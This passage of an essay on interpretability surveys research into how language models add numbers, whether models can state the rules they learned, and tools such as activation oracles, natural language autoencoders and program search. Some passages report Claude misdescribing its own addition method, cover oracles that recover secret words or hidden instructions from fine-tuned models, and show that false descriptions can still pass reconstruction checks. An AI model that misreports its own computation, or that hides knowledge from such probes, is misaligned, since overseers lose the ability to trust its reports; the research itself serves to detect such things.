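In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the equivalent in four general language models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" in which every number is a single token, so the models never received separate digits.

They used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the answer shifted towards the second problem's answer. Only a few attention heads mattered much, and these copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

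To measure how much of the behaviour such a circuit c explains, Nikankin and colleagues define its faithfulness as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)),

where NL is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer. They calculate it for the full model M, for the circuit with everything else set to its average, and for a model with every component set to its average (∅). In the smaller Llama 3 model, the circuit reached 0.96. Only about 200 neurons in each MLP, or 1.5%, were necessary for a high score.

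Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to particular digits. A few such neurons can together pick out an answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180, a second raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The correct answer, 158, is the only number whose score all three raise.

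Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They wrote a program that gives a neuron a pattern's label if the problems that activate the neuron most overlap by more than 60% with the problems the pattern covers. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When they switched off all neurons with a given label, accuracy on the problems it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons chosen by all the labels that apply to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated labels.

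The labels therefore predict on which problems removing neurons will hurt accuracy, but they are much worse at predicting the intact model's mistakes. Failed problems had more heuristics on average than solved ones, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected them to have too few. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker on failed problems. Someone with the complete list of labels could not tell which sums Llama 3 gets wrong, whereas the rule for the small network identifies 445 + 555 as a sum that network gets wrong.

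The list is also very long, with 3,200 neurons for each of four operations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are not important for the other three. Although the list explains something about how the models calculate, nobody could use it to do arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a more orderly conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

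a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first quantity places the numbers along a line, and the others place them on four circles. A line and a circle together form a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

They propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For example, in 36 + 59, 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees on the circle with period 10. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342 degrees, is the position of 95. Because 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away, this circle mainly gives the approximate size of the answer, while circles with shorter periods determine the last digit.

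Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by rebuilding the vector for *a* from the nine quantities and patching it into a run on a different sum. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring both helices to the last position. Several MLPs build the helix of the sum there, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted wave formulas to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons, about 1% of the total. When the formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

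But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. Without that step, their account describes the inputs and output of the addition but not how the model adds. The helix also works less well for some other operations. For multiplication by 1.5, it scored 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose compression.

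### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic approached the same problem without choosing a formula first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

The method starts with a replacement model, a second network that approximates the original's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a single prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. This produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose arrows show how strongly each feature influences other features and the answer. The researchers remove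 weak connections, group related features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the precise path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

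Neither path carries a one, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add separately.

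Claude uses the same table entry in many contexts besides written sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature for 6 plus 9 also helps predict times in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation of 38 or 39 minutes begins at minute 6 and ends at minute 45.

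### A patchwork or a compact mechanism?

These accounts overlap despite their different terms. The neuron for results between 150 and 180, the feature for sums near 92 and the circle with period 100 all represent approximate size. A feature for sums ending in 5 and the circle with period 10 both represent the last digit. A neuron that responds to a slow wave can look like a detector for a range of numbers, and one that responds to a fast wave can look like a detector for a digit. Many of the heuristics could therefore be parts of a helix. Nikankin and colleagues disagree and consider waves only part of the mechanism, since many other heuristics contribute across the four operations.

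*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far for a compact mechanism. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where moving six places from August would also give the answer.

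Feucht and colleagues demonstrated this by transferring the relevant part of the activations from a month question to an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the sum implicit in the month question, such as 14, in over 60% of cases. This figure includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, perhaps because sums of months never require a hundreds digit. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP. The same neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and fall into groups with different periods.

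The mechanism also explains some errors. When the model gave the wrong month, for example when asked for the month twenty months after October, transferring its activations still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts. It often made its mistake later, when converting the sum to a month. But the waves may not be the whole mechanism, because Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times as strong as normal to steer the model towards a chosen sum.

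Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same heuristic neurons work across prompt formats. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified the important neurons for each format separately. The formats shared a small set of neurons, and removing these hurt performance much more than removing random ones.

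They then took problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and how often a shared neuron's heuristic labels were identical in all three formats.

| Operation | Failures repaired | Identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 53.9% |
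| Subtraction | over 97% | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% |
| Division | about 90% from word problems, less consistent from code | 24.8% |

The repairs are weaker evidence of a shared method than they seem. The copied neurons came from a run that had solved the same problem, and they lie in the layers where the answer forms, so copying them could repair the failure even if they carried only the answer. The labels also vary more across formats than the neurons do. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had identical labels in every format, although the labels overlapped considerably. A label such as "responds to results between 150 and 180" may therefore describe how a neuron behaves in one kind of prompt rather than its general function.

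For adding small numbers, the evidence now leans towards a compact mechanism that reuses a few waves. The evidence is less clear for multiplication and division, which the patchwork may describe better. Both accounts could be useful simplifications of something else. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which explain a model's answers through combinations of simple cues but don't uniquely identify how the model computes them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open".

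### Shared parts and single prompts

One task reveals only part of what a component of a language model does, whereas every component of the small addition network is used for addition. Someone who studied the feature for 6 plus 9 only on sums would miss its role in citations. Lindsey and colleagues found another feature that responds to law and government in Texas. It also helps Claude name the capital of the state containing Dallas, although the legal part of its meaning seems irrelevant there. Superposition makes the problem worse for individual neurons.

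Most of the explanations also depend on a particular prompt. An attribution graph explains a single answer, and because it takes the attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in French, the graph did not show a crucial interaction that ran through the attention patterns. They also do not explain how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

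The behaviour to be explained also changes with the prompt. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% of the same multiplications written as Python code, and 65.3% of those written as word problems. An account of how the model handles only the symbolic format would do little to explain why it does so much better on Python code.

### Coverage and cost

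Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples they published are the successes, and they present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

A researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to confirm that understanding with experiments. Even without the experiments, analysing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would take one person five to ten years of full-time work. Nobody would do this, because many of the graphs would presumably look alike, but a researcher who wants a general rule has to check that they do.

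Automation makes this much cheaper. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe the features and sort them into groups, which people normally do by hand. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one, or $500 to $6,000 for 10,000 graphs. In automatic tests of how well a group's description matched its contents, the model's groups scored about as well as groups made by people, or better.

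The system found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In this test, however, Patel and colleagues knew which group to look for. They also tried an open-ended search on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten graphs for people to review, and two were interesting. In one of these, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name of a river that the text had not mentioned.

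The system did badly on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers had already found. This may be because it bases its labels on examples of text. A feature for sums ending in 5 is hard to recognise from such examples, but obvious in a plot of its activity over all pairs of numbers, like the ones Lindsey and colleagues made. Patel and colleagues used a fairly simple procedure on a model with two billion weights, so the method could be improved a lot.

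### The case against a short description

Better tools cannot extract a short rule from a model that doesn't contain one, and there are good reasons to think many models don't. Training rewards correct predictions, whether or not anyone can describe how the network makes them. If a thousand rough heuristics predict the next word as well as a rule does, training does not directly favor the rule.

A counting argument suggests that short descriptions are rare. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of up to 100 bits, so nearly all possible sets of answers have no description that short. Much of what a language model learns is also arbitrary. For example, no rule implies that the capital of Texas is Austin. Stephen Wolfram made a related argument in a 2024 essay, suggesting that training picks out complicated computations that happen to work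 and that may have no simpler explanation.

Work at Anthropic fits this view. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was that the model's mechanisms are complex, even for simple prompts. They conclude that describing them faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

However, the counting argument applies to behaviour chosen at random, and addition is far from random. Training can also favour simple solutions. For example, weight decay led the modular addition network to replace memorised answers with a few waves. Reusing 28 neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours is simpler than learning four separate procedures. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does, so larger models may be more unified in some respects.

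Training doesn't always lead a network to a simpler mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through most of its training and saw its arithmetic heuristics accumulate gradually. They found no sign that a different mechanism came first or that a simpler one took over later, as happens in grokking.

A more promising reply is that nobody needs a short description of the whole model. Someone who wants its rule for addition can leave out Austin and everything else that isn't arithmetic. How well this works depends on how separate the task is from the rest of what the model does, and the citation example suggests the separation is only partial. The argument against short descriptions is convincing for whole language models but unproven for single tasks like addition.

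Automated researchers could test far more hypotheses than people can, which would make searching for a rule cheaper. But a list of 3,200 heuristics would still be too long to use, even if a machine compiled it for a few dollars. Failed searches can't settle the dispute, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour.

None of these studies covers integration, and Naganna and colleagues name algebraic manipulation as a subject for future work.

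### The turn away from full reverse engineering

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers still hoped to reverse engineer their models but acknowledged that this was far away. Their summary for general readers, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, states that developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it with significantly different methods. They also warn that it would probably miss important computations if used to check whether a model is safe.

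In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. The team, led by Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on modular addition, now prefers to start from a practical safety problem and judge its methods by measurable progress on that problem.

Some researchers still seek a full account of a network's mechanisms. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this goal, "ambitious" interpretability, as one of six research orientations, alongside "pragmatic" interpretability. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

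The pragmatic approach may well be better for safety, but it is less likely to produce a readable rule. A probe that reliably flags wrong sums would count as a success even if nobody learned how the model adds.

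## Asking the model to state the rule it has learned

Researchers can ask a language model to state the rule it has learned, which they can't do with the other networks discussed here. The answer comes in English or Python, so they can read it without the interpretation that a probe or an attribution graph requires.

Asking a network to state its rule can only work if the network uses language and learned the rule itself. Lample and Charton's network has a vocabulary of numbers, operators and functions, so it can't process a question in words or produce an answer such as "integrate by parts when one factor is a polynomial". AlphaZero has no language either, so Schut and colleagues had to teach its concepts through examples. A current chatbot can explain how to integrate x cos x, but it learned this from its own training text, so its explanation is not evidence of how a different network does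 it.

Even a model that has learned the rule itself may describe it wrongly, as Claude did when it claimed to have carried the 1 when adding two numbers. To measure how often such descriptions are true, researchers need cases where they already know the rule.

### Nineteen functions with meaningless names

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, created such cases. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, on 96,000 short Python prompts about 19 functions, such as x − 1, 3x + 2 and the remainder after division by 2. Each function had a name of six random letters. About half of the prompts asked for the value of one function at a whole number between −99 and 98. The rest combined functions with each other or with numbers, but used only eight of the 19. One prompt looked like this:

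```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The correct output for −75 is −19. Dividing −75 by 4 gives −18.75, which rounds down to −19, so kwoats could be the function that divides by 4 and rounds down. But it could also be the function that adds 56. No single prompt identifies the function and none contains a definition, so the model has to combine evidence from many prompts.

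After training, the researchers asked questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" and told the model to reply with one line of Python. Since gtipfi computes 3n + 2, a correct answer was `lambda n: 3 * n + 2`. They ran the model's code on a range of inputs, so any equivalent definition counted as correct.

The fine-tuned models could define most of the simple functions. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which is the right kind of function with the wrong constant. They also struggled with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why the models did so much better on x − 1 than on x + 5, and they warn that the results for individual functions are noisy. Some function names also caused errors. When asked about a function called pyalvt, a model replied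 with a memory address, which is what Python displays when it prints a function.

Treutlein and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger constants because GPT-3.5 had probably seen x − 1 many times before. The models could define even x + 883. The larger constants were less familiar, but adding a constant is still a very common kind of rule. The experiment shows that a model can recognise which known rule it has learned, but describing a rule that nobody has written down would be harder.

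The models seem to have worked out the functions during training, not when questioned. An ordinary GPT-3.5 that was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, but not allowed to reason in writing, did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models could also invert functions. For example, a model that had learned x − 1 under a random name could be asked for an input that gives −76, which is −75.

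A correct definition does not show how the model computes the function. A model that answers "divide by 4 and round down" may compute its quotients using thousands of heuristics.

Another experiment in the same work raises the question of whether a model's stated rule should match its training data or its own behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of coin flips, and some of the coins landed heads 80% of the time. When the models predicted further flips of these coins, they all gave heads a probability above 90%. A model that reports 80% is right about the coin but wrong about its own behaviour. The researchers scored the models' free-form answers against both the real coins and the models' predictions. GPT-3.5's answers matched the real coins better, and GPT-4's matched the exaggerated predictions better, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two a model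 reports.

### Two functions without names

When training documents name a function, the model has a cue that there is one function to learn and a label to attach a definition to. Treutlein and colleagues removed the names in a further experiment. For each model, they picked two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder after division by 2. Each training document showed the results of applying one of the chosen functions to three inputs, without naming it. If the pair was x − 1 and 3x, one document might show 76, 45 and −19 becoming 75, 44 and −20, and the next might show −26, −96 and 93 becoming −78, −288 and 279.

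The models learned to produce these outputs almost perfectly. The researchers then listed all five functions and asked which ones could have produced the outputs, counting an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right two. The GPT-3.5 models beat the baseline but still did poorly. So a model can follow a rule almost perfectly but be bad at stating it, even when picking from a short list.

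Integration resembles this case more than the one with named functions. A pair such as x cos x and x sin x + cos x is not labeled with the technique that connects them, so a language model fine-tuned on such pairs would be learning a mixture of unnamed procedures, probably many more than two. The model would also already know calculus, so it could describe integration by parts regardless of what it learned from fine-tuning. A fair test would need an operation invented for the purpose.

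### What later models report

Treutlein and colleagues also ran four of their five tasks on GPT-4, which did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. They left out the fifth task, learning the 19 functions, to save money. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short guide to this research by the scientist who managed the 2024 project, still uses that project as its example of function learning.

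The newer results in the guide mostly concern habits rather than formulas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose the risky option in financial decisions. The training data never mentioned risk, but the model then described itself as risk-loving. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) says more cautiously that this happens "in some circumstances". A single trait is also much easier to report than a procedure with several steps.

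Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so the success rates from 2024 probably understate what today's models could do. But stronger models are also better at producing convincing but wrong definitions, so scoring definitions by running them matters more now.

### Activation oracles

A model may also not state what it has learned, for instance because it was trained to keep it secret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ask a second model what the first has learned. This second model, the oracle, is a copy of the first, fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in English.

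To use it, a researcher runs the first model on some text and records its activations at one layer. The prompt for the oracle contains one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the recorded vector vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the matching placeholder:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.

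The rescaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it is added to. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the first model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on knowledge that researchers had planted in other copies of the first model by fine-tuning. The oracles had never trained on activations from these copies. In the first test, the copy gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In the second, it follows a hidden instruction given in encoded form. In the third, it has learned facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, and the oracle gets only activations from a sentence that states a person's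 name.

| Planted knowledge | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| Facts about fictional people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for a model without oracle training |
| Facts about fictional people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | similar for all ways of training the oracle |

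These are real improvements, and the oracle needs only one question where the earlier methods needed hand-tuned procedures. But when the researchers directly asked the fine-tuned open models open-ended questions about the fictional people, the models got over 80% right. An oracle makes sense when the model conceals what it knows, but otherwise asking the model seems better. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because the activations from a name alone may not clearly contain the facts, and linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

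The planted items are all words, facts or instructions, not procedures. The natural next test would be to apply an oracle to a model fine-tuned on Treutlein and colleagues' 19 functions and ask the oracle what the function kwoats does.

### When the translator guesses

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong. The oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when they have little information.

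Correct answers can also be misleading. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. It would be a serious problem for integration. Suppose a language model integrates x cos x and an oracle receives its activations. An oracle that recovers "x cos x" can answer "integration by parts" because it can do calculus itself, whether or not the first model used that method. The same concern has long applied to probes that are powerful enough to solve the problem themselves, and an oracle is as powerful as the model it examines. The tests with planted knowledge avoid the problem because the text doesn't contain the answer. A rule of calculus is hard to plant in the same way, since every copy of the model has already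 learned it.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* uses better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and training text that the model itself generated to reduce such problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a fine-tuned oracle does not report a particular concept even though the activations contain it. Researchers therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to report a rule as evidence that the rule is absent.

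### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) instead tests how well an activation can be reconstructed from its description. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English text. A second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder that uses English instead of a dictionary.

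Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained such pairs for three Claude models. The rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude's line changed as intended, usually to end in "mouse" or "house". The description had evidently picked up something that affects the output.

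The descriptions are also often wrong about details. For example, they may name a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, tests how much of a description comes from the translator. It reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes were true of the text, but only 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

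Before the main training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from text Claude wrote about what a model might have in mind at a given point. The post describes experiments that changed this text and trained verbalizer-reconstructor pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The first experiment added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. The main training removed the sentence within the first 100 of its 780 steps, because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

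Then they told Claude to write falsehoods. At the end of training, 99.3% of the resulting verbalizer's claims were still implausible, meaning not true of the text. Yet the rebuilt vectors captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a pair that had started from honest descriptions. Even in that pair, only 7.6% of the verbalizer's claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% before the main training.

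A false description can work this well partly because it still quotes the last few words of the text correctly, and these give the reconstructor most of the information it needs. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached 67%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar effect in a version whose verbalizer receives activations from 12 positions. That version's descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, captured 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the full system. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem so far, because the descriptions still scored well on its other tests.

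Qwen2.5-7B is small and the training set was a fifth of the usual size, so the numbers may not hold for the large Claude models. But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, more subtly, that checks can confirm that a description tracks some state of the model without confirming what that state is. Suppose an activation is described as the model's belief that someone is testing it, and such descriptions become rarer when researchers make the prompt more realistic. The result would be the same if the activation only recorded that the prompt looks artificial. For integration, "the model is integrating by parts" and "the problem is a polynomial times a cosine" would describe nearly the same set of activations. Only the first description is about a rule, and ordinary checks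 would not tell the two apart.

These translators may still help locate a rule that fine-tuning has added. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a pair trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in accuracy. A researcher could therefore train a model on a hidden function and use the pair to describe what changed.

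### Words the model is ready to use

One way to avoid a translator's guesses is to read words out of an activation using the model's own weights instead, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They look for the words that an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a derivative. If someone nudges the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, the residual stream at the final layer changes a little at that position and all later ones. The derivative records how much each number at the end responds to each number at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

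J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ converts it into the form it would typically have at the final layer. The model's usual output step then scores every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. J_ℓ is averaged over prompts because an activation may promote a word on a single prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, and averaging keeps only the general tendency.

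When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such small combinations of words the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

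This suggests which rules a model might be able to put into words. If it solves an integral internally in several steps, some intermediate results may pass through the J-space, where a researcher could read them. Skills that run automatically may not pass through it. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and these could well include the small heuristics it uses to add numbers.

The basic lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It could show "sin" but not 2x sin x, the integrand left after integrating x² cos x by parts. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. But even a complete list of words, like a list of features, would not show which word led to which.

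### Asking for a program instead

Someone who mainly wants a usable rule can ask a language model to write one that fits the examples, then check the result. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) does this with LLM-PV (propose and verify), in which a language model proposes a program, runs it on the examples, and revises it based on the failures.

With only 100 examples, networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned language models stayed close to chance on tasks such as parity and bracket matching, while LLM-PV found the rules. On a shifted version of the test for prime numbers, LLM-PV reached 80.6% accuracy. Fine-tuning did better on a task with a local pattern, but reached at most 61.5%. Parity can be computed in one line of Python, although Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on it at longer lengths.

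A hundred yes-or-no examples can be enough to rule out programs unrelated to the task, since each has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching them all by luck. Even a search through a million such programs is very unlikely to find a match. Nearly correct programs are harder to rule out. One that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes 100 random examples with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a long search may well find several. Using more examples helps, and so does preferring short programs.

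Finding the rule depends heavily on tools. Open-weight models that could not run code found one only occasionally. Asking a model to label new inputs directly from the examples was also a poor substitute, because the model never has to state a rule that someone can run.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied the same idea to open mathematical problems in 2023. A language model wrote programs to construct large sets of points in a finite geometry, with no three points in a line, and an evaluator scored the sets. One program produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. Mathematicians could verify the set without knowing anything about the language model.

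Integration is well suited to this, because differentiation checks any answer. Suppose a model proposes the following rule for a polynomial p:

∫ p cos x dx = p sin x + p′ cos x − p″ sin x − p‴ cos x + …,

where the signs continue in pairs and the sum stops when the derivatives of p reach zero. For p = x it gives x sin x + cos x. For p = x² it gives x² sin x + 2x cos x − 2 sin x. To prove the rule in general, differentiate the right-hand side. Each term produces two pieces, and everything cancels between neighbouring terms except p cos x. The rule fits in a few lines of code, a student can use it, and the proof covers every polynomial.

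None of this is evidence about any network. The proof would still be valid if Lample and Charton's network got every one of these integrals wrong, and it doesn't make the network easier to understand.

### Programs that describe a network

A program written from examples can describe a network if the examples are the network's own answers, including its mistakes. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model can call a hidden function on inputs of its choice and is instructed to test edge cases before writing the function as Python code. The hidden function could be a network. For Charton's greatest common divisor network, the ideal program would be the rule he worked out from its outputs. For the integration network, the program would have to reproduce errors such as the one on 17 cos(83x). Such a program would match the network's outputs without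 showing how the network computes them.

Reading the weights would come closer to that. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a language model wrote the weights of a small network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. Two models then turned these weights back into Python code that plays exactly the same games. But the paper calls such networks "programs in disguise", because the model had first worked out a strategy and then encoded it as weights. On handwritten digits, where there was no program to encode, the network that the model wrote did worse than a simple template classifier. In the same paper, leading models showed very limited ability to examine small language models by reading their weights without further tools, and relied largely on heuristics. The integration network was trained, so it is much more like those small language models than like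 the Breakout player.

### Models that integrate in writing

Current language models usually solve integrals by writing out steps. For x cos x, a model will typically state u and v′ and write the remaining integral before giving the answer. An algebra system can check every line. In Lample and Charton's network, researchers would have to look for these intermediate results in the activations. Writing the steps can also help the model reach the answer, because it produces each token from the text so far, including the remaining integral.

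The derivation may still leave out part of the computation. Evans gives 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) as an example of the kind of calculation that language models can do without writing intermediate steps. A model that can do this could compute an answer to an easy integral before it writes "let u = x", and then write out the textbook method.

The derivation also covers only one problem, and it records the choice of technique without showing how the model made it. Someone who wants to learn to integrate could collect thousands of derivations, note which u and v the model chose in each, and use program search to look for a short rule that predicts the choices. If one exists, people could use it without the model, as with the two preferences from the network for Buchberger's algorithm. But the rule would describe only the model's choices.

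## Checking that the recovered rule is the one the network uses

A rule can predict every answer a network gives and still be wrong about how the network gets them. Researchers can test a proposed rule in four ways, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest: comparing it with the network on held-out inputs, comparing them on inputs where rival rules disagree, changing the network's internal values, and using the rule to prove a guarantee about the network. Researchers have not agreed on how much testing is enough. Barez and colleagues report that recent papers still call for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

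### Comparing answers

The easiest test is to run the rule and the network on inputs that weren't used to find the rule. If they agree on all of 5,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.06% (3/5,000) of inputs. This bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way. Lample and Charton's networks, for example, behaved very differently on problems from another generator.

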